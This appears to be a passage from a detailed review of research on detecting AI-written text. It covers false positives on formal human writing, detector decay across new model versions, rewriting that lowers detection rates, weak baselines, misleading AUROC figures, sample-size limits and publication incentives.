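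*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) describes tests designed around this problem. The researchers trained classifiers on human and ChatGPT answers, chose one threshold for each on held-out texts from the same collection, and never adjusted it again. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of human texts that a detector recognises as human. RoBERTa reached 99.5% on familiar questions and answers and averaged 77.9% across the five genres of the M4 benchmark. BERT, an older model of the same kind, went from 98.3% to 79.6%. The two averages are close, but the false positives fell on different writers:

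| Human texts in M4 | Wrongly flagged by BERT | Wrongly flagged by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 9.9% | 51.6% |
| WikiHow guides | 6.6% | 49.2% |
| Reddit posts | 0.9% | 46.1% |
| arXiv abstracts | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Peer reviews | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Neither classifier has a single false positive rate that a user could rely on. RoBERTa's perfect record on arXiv abstracts may be partly due to the line breaks in M4's human abstracts, which RoBERTa can use and BERT can't.

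The team's best detector combined DeBERTa with 30 measured text features. Its balanced accuracy was 99.6% on familiar questions and answers, 86.0% on M4 and 71.9% on a large outside collection, where it wrongly flagged 44% of the human texts. The researchers had chosen the threshold to maximise balanced accuracy. A vendor worried about false accusations would choose a stricter threshold and miss more AI text. The same detector caught 99.6% of answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but 82.7% from the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro. The paper calls the Gemini 3.0 Pro test a "harder setting", so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

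### Do detectors have to flag polished writing?

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that detectors will always disadvantage people who write formal, fluent prose. The argument starts from the fact that AI text is now more predictable than most professional writing. At equal length, between 74% and 98% of text from 2025 commercial AI models had lower perplexity than the median professional human text. Baidya and colleagues similarly found that the median perplexity of AI answers was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of human answers.

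An ideal detector would compare how likely a text is to come from an AI with how likely it is to come from a person:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{AI})}{p(x \mid \text{human})}$$

A detector that measures only predictability estimates something like the top of this fraction and ignores the bottom. A polished essay is likely under both, but the detector counts only the evidence for AI. If predictability is all it uses, its false positive rate on formal writers has a minimum:

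$$\text{FPR}_{\text{formal}} \ge \text{TPR} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures how far apart AI text and formal human text are in predictability, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. With a $\delta$ of 0.5, a detector that catches 90% of AI text must wrongly flag at least 40% of formal human texts, wherever its threshold is set.

Smirnov argues that what trained classifiers learn beyond predictability mostly fails on text from new AI models. A simple classifier built on a language model that had never been trained for detection reached an AUROC of 0.752 on new AI models, compared with 0.831 after full training. Since guessing gives 0.5, about three quarters of the detector's advantage over guessing was present before training. Smirnov then split a trained detector's signal into the part already in the language model, which had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86 on new AI models,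 and the part added by training, which had 0.55 to 0.60. When Smirnov compared AI and human texts that the detector's language model represented as equally typical, the AUROC on new AI models fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

The signal that works on new AI models also gets formal writers flagged. A public ChatGPT detector, set to wrongly flag 1% of informal human answers, flagged 56% of formal student essays. Smirnov's own detector, built on the language model ELECTRA, flagged 40%. When set to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar AI models, it flagged 69% of formal human texts from collections it hadn't trained on, but only 13% when the subject matter was familiar. Six families of technical fixes either left the false flags in place or ruined detection of new models.

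With the threshold set to catch 90% of familiar AI text, Smirnov's detector wrongly flagged 8% of formal essays by native speakers and about 0.1% of essays by English learners. In Liang and colleagues' 2023 experiment with TOEFL essays, English learners were the group more often wrongly flagged.

Smirnov also compared 56 detectors and found none that was both fair to formal writers and good at detecting text from unfamiliar AI models. But this finding depends on the choice of cutoff, because one detector, Fakespot, had an AUROC of 0.995 on unfamiliar models and missed the fairness cutoff of 0.5 by less than 0.005.

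The argument holds only for detectors that depend almost entirely on predictability, and Smirnov reports several exceptions. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which adjust for how predictable a text should be, did not favour informal writers over formal ones. On an eight-billion-parameter classifier, a new threshold cut false flags on *New York Times* articles from 61% to 16%, and the classifier still caught 90% of AI text. Training on labelled formal human writing also helped. In one experiment a few dozen examples removed the bias, but in another they cut false flags on formal essays only from 68% to 42%. Fixing one group's error rate sometimes raised another's.

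Commercial detectors trained on large and varied collections of human text have had this kind of help, and their false positive rates don't fit the argument. Journal abstracts are very formal, yet Pangram flagged almost none of those from before ChatGPT in the study by Karr and colleagues or in Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Pangram 4.1 flagged no fully human documents and caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written ones. A detector therefore doesn't have to flag polished writers if its developers have collected enough polished human writing.

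The trade-off may still exist in another form. A detector that avoids false flags by learning detailed differences between human text and text from the AI models it was trained on could miss text from other models. Pangram's record with new models is consistent with this, though having too few training examples from those models would explain it equally well.

### Text that somebody has rewritten

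Rewriting AI text lowers detection rates, and the size of the drop depends on the detector and on how much of the text changes. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports that Pangram caught 96.0% of ordinary AI-written scientific abstracts but 27.0% of abstracts rewritten to evade it. Baidya and colleagues found that heavy rewriting cut one classifier's true positive rate from 99.5% to 67.5%, but another's only from 100% to 91%.

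Light rewriting by a small AI model raised AUROC in nine of ten comparisons, making the text easier to detect, perhaps because the second model added patterns of its own. In the remaining comparison, DistilBERT's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.951, according to the paper's table, although the paper states that there were no exceptions. A TPR measured on unedited AI output can therefore be too high or too low for edited text, and it is hard to guess which without a test.

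### Why accuracy figures expire

The most detailed evidence on new AI models comes from Nakajima and Mizuno. They used 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 journal abstracts that predate ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of other human-written abstracts.

Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. In practice, a new version usually comes out before anyone has training examples from it, so the researchers also tested detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions. These detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

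The loss doesn't build up steadily with time. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by Qwen3.8. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models failed on an older model, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Vocabulary seems to explain much of this. The more two versions differed in word frequencies, the worse detection carried over between them (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their company's earlier models.

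The commercial detector Pangram showed the same weakness. Ren and colleagues tested version 3.3.2 after the release of GPT-5.4 and found that it labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Nakajima and Mizuno report that the same version missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Both studies had models rewrite human abstracts, and such rewrites are harder to detect than text a model writes from scratch, but Pangram had detected older models' rewrites well.

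Newer models aren't always harder to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that one detector's F1 rose by about 0.11 for each year later that a model came out. *LLMTrace* warns against attributing this to the models' newness, because the training data included text from many recent commercial models but from few of the small, old ones in the test. Performance seems to depend on whether the detector has trained on similar text.

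NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened submissions to its 2026 position paper track with the detector Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Authors who had used a model unfamiliar to the detector were presumably more likely to get through, which would be unfair to those who had used a familiar one.

Human writing changes too, so false positive rates can go out of date. Ren and colleagues used human abstracts from 2010 to train a method that uses word frequencies to estimate the share of AI-written sentences in a collection. It estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, when the true share was close to zero. Because the method doesn't judge single texts, this figure isn't the false positive rate of a product like Turnitin's. But the low false positive rates reported for commercial detectors mostly come from writing that predates ChatGPT,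 and this result suggests they may not hold as human writing changes.

Visokay and colleagues built such a change into their estimate of AI text on the web by letting the detectors' error rates shift once after generative AI arrived. They had to assume how large a shift to allow because they had no recent pages of known origin to measure it on.

### What retraining can restore

Once developers have examples from a new model, retraining can restore most of the lost accuracy, as it did for the audio detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. It is harder to cover many models at once. Nakajima and Mizuno tried three ways of using all 23 versions:

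| Approach | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 separate detectors, flag if any one does | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on a mix of all versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| 23 separate detectors with a joint threshold | About 1% | About 17% |

Each of the 23 detectors wrongly flags only 1% of human abstracts, but if their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag $1 - 0.99^{23}$, or about 21%. The real figure is lower because the detectors often flag the same abstracts. A joint threshold looks like the best compromise because it kept the median true positive rate across all versions at 99.3%. But it still missed one in six rewrites by the newest model, even though one of the detectors had trained on that model's text.

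Retraining also can't help a detector with a model that came out yesterday, and it doesn't correct verdicts that an older version has already given. To keep up with changes in human writing, developers need recent texts that they know people wrote without AI. Ren and colleagues note that these are expensive, because developers may have to pay writers and find a way to make sure they don't use AI.

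Ren and colleagues propose adjusting the detector to each new batch of submissions instead. Texts from the same AI model resemble one another, so a large batch can reveal a cluster that differs from known human writing, even if no text in the batch is labelled. Their method caught 93.3% of the rewritten abstracts, compared with 27.0% for Pangram. The method could suit a conference with thousands of submissions, but a teacher with one suspicious essay has no batch to compare it with.

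## How do comparisons, metrics and sample sizes flatter a detector?

Even with sound data, researchers choose which detector to use as a baseline, which measure to report, how many versions to try and how many texts to test. Ren and colleagues' method beat Pangram by a wide margin, but only their method could adjust to the batch, so the gap doesn't show that their method would beat a rival that could also adjust.

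### Beating an old detector

Shen, Wang and colleagues examined the choice of baseline in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*. They took four benchmarks whose creators had each recommended a detector, and trained an ordinary classifier on the same data, using RoBERTa with one added layer to give the verdict and no parts designed for detecting AI. They argue that earlier papers had measured progress against a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2. Later researchers used that classifier without retraining it, so a new detector trained on a benchmark's own data may beat it easily even if the new design adds nothing.

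The largest gap was on peer reviews. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used reviews that five AI models wrote of papers submitted to two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. It proposed a detector called Anchor, which has a language model review the same paper and flags a submitted review if its content is too similar. Yu and colleagues compared Anchor with 18 free detectors that had not been trained on these reviews. With thresholds meant to give a 0.1% false positive rate, Anchor caught 63.5% of GPT-4o's reviews and Binoculars, the best of the 18, caught 17.1%. When Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the reviews used to set Anchor's threshold, it caught 100%. It also beat Anchor on reviews by Llama and Qwen, whose reviews were not in the training data.

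Anchor uses the training reviews only to set a threshold, so RoBERTa made much more use of the same data. But this can't fully explain the result, because a larger RoBERTa trained on only 1,000 texts from another benchmark caught 89.1% of the AI peer reviews at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, Anchor caught between 82% and 89% of the reviews by the three commercial models.

Results on the other three benchmarks were closer. *DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) introduced a detector of the same name and MIRAGE, a benchmark with text from 17 AI models. *FAID* (Ta, Van and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector that sorts academic writing into human, AI and mixed. *MAGE* (2023) compared several existing methods on ten collections of text and found that Longformer, a model that can read eight times as much text at once as RoBERTa, did best.

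| Benchmark and test | Measure | Recommended detector | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews by GPT-4o | TPR at 0.1% FPR | 63.5% | 100% |
| MIRAGE | TPR at 5% FPR | 77.3% | 85.9% |
| FAID, familiar text | Accuracy | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| FAID, new AI models | Accuracy | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| FAID, new subject | Accuracy | 62.8% | 72.7% |
| MAGE, familiar text | Balanced accuracy | 90.5% | 89.2% |
| MAGE, paraphrased text | Balanced accuracy | 66.9% | 68.6% |

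Shen and colleagues conclude that plain RoBERTa "matches or exceeds" the specialised detectors, which slightly overstates its performance. They call the result on familiar FAID text a tie, but they used only the English part of the benchmark, where the FAID detector is 96.4% accurate and RoBERTa made about 75% more mistakes. On MIRAGE, the smaller version of RoBERTa matched DetectAnyLLM's AUROC and fell slightly behind on three other measures. The larger version beat DetectAnyLLM on all four measures, but DetectAnyLLM might have done better with a newer language model. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, that change raised its true positive rate from 75.7% to 85.8%.

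The complaint about the GPT-2 classifier is also too broad, though it fits the peer review study best. Ta and colleagues didn't use the classifier, and one of their baselines was a RoBERTa trained for the same task. *MAGE* reports trying trained versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 before settling on Longformer. Fu and colleagues did include the old classifier, but they also included ImBD, a much stronger rival trained on the same data as their own detector.

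Even a baseline of the right kind can be weak. On texts about a new subject, the FAID detector beat Ta and colleagues' RoBERTa by ten points but lost to Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa by ten. The first RoBERTa was right on 52.8% of the texts and the second on 72.7%. Both teams used the same size of model, but Ta and colleagues cut texts off at 256 tokens instead of 512 and trained on Vietnamese as well as English.

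Comparing a new detector with untrained ones still helps someone without training data choose which program to download, but it can't show that the new design caused an improvement. The old classifier also isn't always the weakest. On MAGE, which contains text from many older AI models, its AUROC was 0.725, while the RoBERTas trained on the other three benchmarks reached at most 0.605.

Authors can also make a fair comparison sound more dramatic. The abstract of *DetectAnyLLM* announces an improvement of "over a 70%", which readers could easily take for a rise in accuracy. Fu and colleagues calculate it as

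$$\text{improvement} = \frac{\text{new} - \text{old}}{1 - \text{old}}$$

Relative improvement is the share of the old detector's shortfall from a perfect score that the new detector removes. On one set of texts, ImBD had an AUROC of 0.860 and DetectAnyLLM 0.953, an improvement of 66%. The largest improvement in the main MIRAGE results is 69.1%, though there is one of 74% in a side experiment with a newer language model and one of 80% on an older test set. By the same formula, the larger RoBERTa improved on DetectAnyLLM's AUROC by 44%.

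### A high AUROC and few catches

Shen and colleagues also tested each RoBERTa on benchmarks it had not trained on. They reported both AUROC and the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and the two often conflicted.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AI text caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAID | Peer reviews | 0.949 | 83.2% |
| MAGE | Peer reviews | 0.931 | 52.9% |
| MIRAGE | FAID | 0.920 | 4.2% |
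| Peer reviews | FAID | 0.785 | 34.0% |

The classifier trained on MIRAGE has a much higher AUROC on FAID's texts than the one trained on peer reviews, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches about an eighth as much AI text. Each figure comes from a single training run, so another might give a somewhat different result.

An example with 100 human and 100 AI texts shows how a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 can catch so few. Eight human texts score highest, all the AI texts come next, and the other 92 human texts score lowest. A random AI text then outscores a random human one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags only one human text is above every AI text, so it catches none of them. Lowering it enough to catch any AI text means wrongly flagging all eight of the top-scoring human texts.

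AUROC is the average true positive rate over all possible false positive rates. If $f$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(f)\,df$$

AUROC averages a detector's true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. False positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, so a detector that catches nothing at those rates could still have an AUROC of 0.99. Yu and colleagues point out that only the lowest false positive rates usually matter in practice.

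*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) proposes an average that gives more weight to low false positive rates, with the weight halving for every five-percentage-point increase in the rate. This is an improvement, but half of the total weight is still on false positive rates above 5%, which few universities would accept, and only about 13% is on rates below 1%.

AUROC can also understate improvement. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten collections and tested it on the tenth, holding out each collection in turn. They then adapted the detector using ten human and ten AI texts from the held-out collection, and combined the adapted detector's scores with the original's. The average AUROC rose only from 0.934 to 0.947, but the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 58.8% to 69.0%. Combining the scores raised AUROC on all ten collections,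 but lowered the true positive rate on one of them from 66.2% to 63.6%.

### The best of twenty tries

Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a detector, all of them right on exactly 90% of texts in the long run, and tests each on 500 texts. The measured accuracies will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} = 0.0134$$

or 1.34 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the chance that none of the 20 lands more than $z$ standard deviations above the truth is $\Phi(z)^{20}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance for a single version. The average of the highest result follows from this:

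$$E[\text{best}] = 0.90 + \sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,d\!\left[\Phi(z)^{20}\right] \approx 0.90 + 1.87 \times 0.0134 = 0.925$$

If a team tests twenty versions of a detector that are all 90% accurate on 500 texts and publishes only the best result, it will report about 92.5% on average, which is 2.5 points too high. With nine versions, the best result would still be two points too high. With twenty versions and 5,000 texts, it would be only 0.8 points too high.

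In practice, versions of one detector tend to fail on the same texts, which makes the inflation smaller. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) gives correlations for one family of language models on a knowledge test: 0.46 when the researchers resampled single questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects. These correlations would cut the inflation from 2.5 points to 1.8 or 0.7.

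Readers usually can't make this correction because they don't know how many versions a team tried. The same paper therefore calculates how many hidden tries would undermine a claim. It also reports that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a public ranking site before one release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and found that privately testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Some of such a gain can be real if the versions differ in quality.

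Shen and colleagues disclose that they tried nine fixed ways of mixing the two detectors' scores, as well as mixes that depended on how confident one detector was, and reported the best. The best mix had a true positive rate of 69.0%, compared with 63.6% for the best fixed mix. They chose it on the same ten collections they used to measure it, so part of that lead may be luck.

### What zero errors can prove

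Small samples also limit what a team can claim about a single detector. If the true false positive rate is $p$, the chance of no false positives in $n$ independent human texts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector flags none of n human texts, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its false positive rate at about 3/n. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 older journal abstracts in the study by Karr and colleagues, which shows only that each detector's false positive rate on such abstracts was probably below 1%. For the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?*, the limit is 1.5%.

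A vendor that claims one false positive in 10,000 texts would need to test about 30,000 human-written texts without an error to support the claim. A detector whose true rate is exactly one in 10,000 would pass that test only 5% of the time, because it would make three errors on average. If its true rate were one in 100,000, it would pass about 74% of the time. With a larger test, the vendor could still support the claim after a few errors.

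The texts also have to be independent of one another and similar to those the detector will check. Thirty thousand essays by 300 students are weaker evidence than one essay each by 30,000 students, because a detector that wrongly flags one essay may flag others by the same student for the same stylistic reasons. Ta and colleagues tested FAID on 200 texts that five volunteers produced with popular chatbots, and it classified 88.5% of them correctly. Sampling error alone would put the true accuracy between about 84% and 93%, but the uncertainty is greater because so few people produced the texts.

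Small samples also make results at a fixed false positive rate less precise. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested detectors on three collections with 600 human texts each, so a 1% false positive rate in one collection means six texts wrongly flagged. With six errors in 600, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.2%. On average, Binoculars caught 93.5% of text that AI models wrote directly but only 15.1% of human text that the models had rewritten. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, but chance could explain Binoculars' two-point lead over Fast-DetectGPT on the direct text.

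Some tests have larger samples. Yu and colleagues used about 20,800 human reviews written before ChatGPT for their main peer review results, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% would be based on about 21 wrongly flagged reviews.

Studies with fewer cases can report higher accuracy because chance has more effect in small samples. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, found this pattern in research that uses machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. More data should improve a classifier or leave it unchanged, so they attribute the pattern to repeated use of the same test data and to researchers publishing mainly their high scores. After correcting for both, they estimated that diagnosis of schizophrenia from brain scans can reach about 73% accuracy, with a range of 70% to 81%. A later study of 1,100 people reported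 80%. Their estimate for autism was 87%, but a study of 1,026 people reached only 75%, so the correction may still be too optimistic for autism.

### Missing files and convenient thresholds

A detector may fail to process some files, and leaving these out of the results can raise its score. Suppose it can't read 100 of 1,000 AI-generated files and catches 855 of the remaining 900. Its developers could report a true positive rate of 95%, but a user whose files all need checking would get 85.5%. In general, if a share $d$ of the AI files is missing and the detector catches a share $r$ of the others, then

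$$(1-d)\,r \;\le\; \text{TPR} \;\le\; (1-d)\,r + d$$

Readers can work out both limits if a report gives the number of missing files. *Attacking Only Half the Data* discloses a single exclusion, a paraphrased text containing only an ellipsis, which one detector could not score. Perrone and Romano kept all their faulty AI texts, including very short ones and refusals to write. These made up 0.67% of the total, so removing them could hardly have changed the overall results.

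Researchers can leave out detectors as well as files. Yu and colleagues omitted from their main table any baseline detector that caught less than 1% of AI reviews at the 1% setting. They disclose the omission, which makes the baselines look better as a group.

Thresholds can matter far more. When a paper reports a true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, the researchers have often set the threshold using the scores of the human texts in the test, as Shen and colleagues did for each of MAGE's ten collections. A user without labelled texts of the new kind would have to keep the old threshold, and the results would be much worse. The original RoBERTa gave 60.4% of the human texts a score of at least 0.95, so the usual threshold of 0.5 would have wrongly flagged at least that many. The 58.8% true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate required a threshold that this user could not have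 known.

In *MAGE*'s tests on unfamiliar subjects, Longformer had an AUROC of 0.93 but misclassified 62% of human texts. Adjusting the threshold with 0.1% of the data from the new subject greatly reduced the problem. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) notes that the MAGE team made this adjustment for unfamiliar data, whereas its own replication usually kept the default threshold. Both choices are legitimate, but only the default shows how the detector would perform for a user who can't adjust the threshold.

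Ayoobi and colleagues recognise that users must fix a threshold in advance, and they include a measure of stability in their overall score. But they find the threshold that best separates human from AI writing for each kind of text, then measure how much the false positive rate varies between these thresholds. If the best threshold were 0.2 for news and 0.9 for essays, with a false positive rate of 2% for both, the detector would count as perfectly stable, even though a user with one threshold for both could still get very different error rates.

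Yu and colleagues used a better procedure. They set thresholds on one group of ICLR reviews, applied them unchanged to other reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, and published both the intended and the actual false positive rates. The Binoculars detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of human-written reviews when the target was 0.1%. A weaker detector, s5, reached 1.7% in one test when the target was 1%.

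## Do conferences, journals and vendors reward inflated figures?

Yu and colleagues could have published only their target false positive rates, and few readers would have noticed. Critics of machine-learning research think the field gives authors too little reason to be so careful. In their account, reviewers prefer papers that report a new best score. Even honest authors can raise their scores without making up numbers, because they can choose among many datasets, baselines, measures and thresholds, and they tend to keep the choices that help. Failed experiments go unpublished, and researchers who later find a mistake get little credit for correcting it.

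There is good evidence from other fields that authors use weak baselines and leave out failures. There is less evidence that reviewers prefer high scores or that corrections go unrewarded.

### Do reviewers prefer high scores?

Authors often claim state-of-the-art results in their abstracts. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six large AI conferences for "state-of-the-art" and its variants. In 2025 the phrase appeared in 5,974 of 20,610 abstracts, or 29%. The share ranged from 20% at ACL, a language conference, to 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The overall share was slightly higher in 2021, at 33%. The search also counts abstracts reporting that state-of-the-art systems fail, and it misses claims worded differently, such as "the best performance".

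Oh counted only accepted papers. If rejected papers use the phrase just as often, it may not help anyone get published. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) includes rejected papers, covering more than 28,000 submissions to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Acceptance correlated with prompt and substantial replies to reviewers, clearer writing and earlier submission. These correlations don't settle whether a higher benchmark score would have helped. Saidi and colleagues assume in their statistical model that a result gets published only if its accuracy is above some threshold, but the model doesn't distinguish between poor results that reviewers reject and those that authors never submit.

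*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) suggests that reviewers might steer research on deepfake detectors toward standard benchmarks without meaning to. Reviewers can compare results on a standard benchmark with those of earlier detectors, using a familiar measure, but a researcher who tests on recordings of scam calls must first persuade them that the test makes sense. Raza sorted 438 papers from 2017 to 2025 by topic. Of the 389 that dealt with a specific threat, 276 (71%) were about face swaps and similar videos of public figures, and none were about detecting fakes during a live call or stream. Reviewers may not be the main cause, though. Raza also points out that telephone companies and the police hold most recordings of scam calls, and that the press pays more attention to political deepfakes.

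Reviewers may also be unable to spot an inflated score. At conferences, they usually have little more than the paper to go on. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of AI systems that carry out research and write papers. The audit's judgments about flaws such as leakage and picking results after the fact were right in 53.7% of cases when based on the finished paper alone, and in 81.5% when files from the research process were also available.

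Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how careless reviewing could sustain itself. Let $x$ be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, and $y$ the share of reviews that rely on quick signs of quality instead of careful checking. The extra payoffs from these two practices are

$$\text{author's gain} = \alpha + \beta y \qquad \text{reviewer's gain} = \gamma + \kappa x$$

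If $\beta$ is positive, authors gain more from writing for acceptance when more reviewers are careless. If $\kappa$ is positive, careless reviewing saves more effort when more authors write for acceptance, for instance because they submit more papers. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are negative but $\alpha+\beta$ and $\gamma+\kappa$ are positive, authors and reviewers do best by being as careful or careless as everyone else, so a field could get stuck in either state. The simulations use illustrative numbers, so they show that such a trap is possible but not that any real conference is in one.

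### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

The most thorough evidence on authors' choices comes from physics. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research on equations that describe how fluids move. Computers normally solve these equations with standard numerical methods, which can run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster.

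McGreivy and Hakim call a comparison fair only if the two methods are compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the standard method is efficient for the problem. Without the first condition, a researcher could make a method look far faster than itself by comparing a rough version with a precise one.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared the speed of a machine-learning method with that of a standard one. Of these, 76 reported that the machine-learning method was faster, four reported that it was slower, and two reported similar or mixed results. Of the 76 favorable comparisons, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, two were doubtful and 14 seemed fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim made these judgments themselves, but they gave authors the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

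McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten of the papers with a stronger baseline, and the standard method outperformed the network in seven. Lu and colleagues had reported a network 24 times faster than the standard method, but it was ten times slower than the stronger baseline. A method that Tang and colleagues had reported as 12 times faster was between 35 and 500 times slower. The other three networks kept an advantage, but two of their speedups shrank from a thousandfold to sevenfold. Seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field, because all ten papers had weak baselines to begin with and they were mostly highly cited ones on simpler problems.

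The study also concerns another field, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how large its effect is among AI detectors. Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem with baselines in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, but they looked at only four benchmarks.

A second review, this time of classifiers, found even more basic mistakes. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) examines 101 papers that used the same public dataset to recognise emotions from brain recordings. At least 88 appeared to contain one or more of four errors. In 58, the researchers seemed to have cut each recording into pieces and put pieces of the same recording in both the training and the test data.

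Khan and colleagues reproduced this error deliberately. When they left the recordings whole, their classifier was right about 53% of the time, where guessing would give roughly 50%. Accuracy rose above 90% when they cut each recording into six pieces, and was close to 100% with 60 pieces. When they kept all the pieces of a recording together, accuracy stayed at about 52%. They got a similar pattern from sensors attached to a watermelon, with labels assigned at random.

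Reviewers accepted these papers and also let authors choose which earlier results to compare with their own. Of 21 papers with a table of earlier results, only four included a result better than their own. Thirteen left out at least three better results that had already been published. Some authors may not have known about those results or may have distrusted them, with good reason if the earlier scores were inflated too.

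### How much does first place mean?

Even a fair comparison may support less than "state-of-the-art" suggests. A method usually earns the label by having the best average over several datasets. Oh tested whether such leads are large, consistent and stable. Let $\delta_d$ be how far the leader is ahead on dataset $d$, with average $\bar\delta$ and standard deviation $s_\delta$ over $k$ datasets. The three checks are

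$$\frac{\bar\delta}{s_\delta} > 0.2 \qquad \frac{\text{datasets won}}{k} > 0.6 \qquad \frac{\text{fewest removals that end the lead}}{k} > 0.2$$

Suppose a new detector is ten points more accurate than an old one on one collection and half a point less accurate on nine others. Its average is 0.55 points higher, so its developers could claim the best score. But it fails all three checks. Its average lead is only about 0.17 times the standard deviation of the differences across collections, it is more accurate on just one collection in ten, and without that collection its average is lower than the old detector's.

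Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards for tasks such as answering questions, recognising speech and forecasting. On each, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models, or among all 14 where a leaderboard had fewer than 20. The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% on a general knowledge test to 75% on a forecasting benchmark. When Oh scored the same forecasts with a measure that gives less weight to large errors, the forecasting share fell to 62%. Across all ten leaderboards, 891 of 1,702 pairs (52%) failed. Oh also writes that the rate stays above 50% on all ten even with more lenient thresholds, but this can't be right, because four are already below 50% at the standard thresholds.

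Most of these pairs don't involve the top model, so they don't affect claims of a record. On the knowledge test, however, failures were most common among the top ten models, where such claims matter most. None of the ten leaderboards ranks AI detectors. A detector could also pass all three checks and still have an inflated score if every collection contained the same shortcut, because the checks measure only how broad a lead is.

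### Failures that nobody publishes

McGreivy and Hakim also took a random sample of papers that use machine learning on such equations. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad results, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones.

Papers might report wins because their methods really are faster, so McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers that used a type of neural network widely known to be slower than standard methods. Only five of the abstracts mentioned speed relative to a standard method, and only seven of the papers mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed to be faster than a standard method, 61 mentioned speed in the abstract. Part of that difference comes from selection, because the 76 included only papers that reported a win on speed. The seven in 60 is more convincing, although this assumes the authors knew their method was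 slower. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

Most of the failures that detection researchers publish are those of other people's detectors. Miyachi and Uys, however, reported their own company's poor results on fake videos.

### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that conferences make published mistakes hard to correct. Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, which generally have no way to attach a correction to a paper or force its authors to withdraw it.

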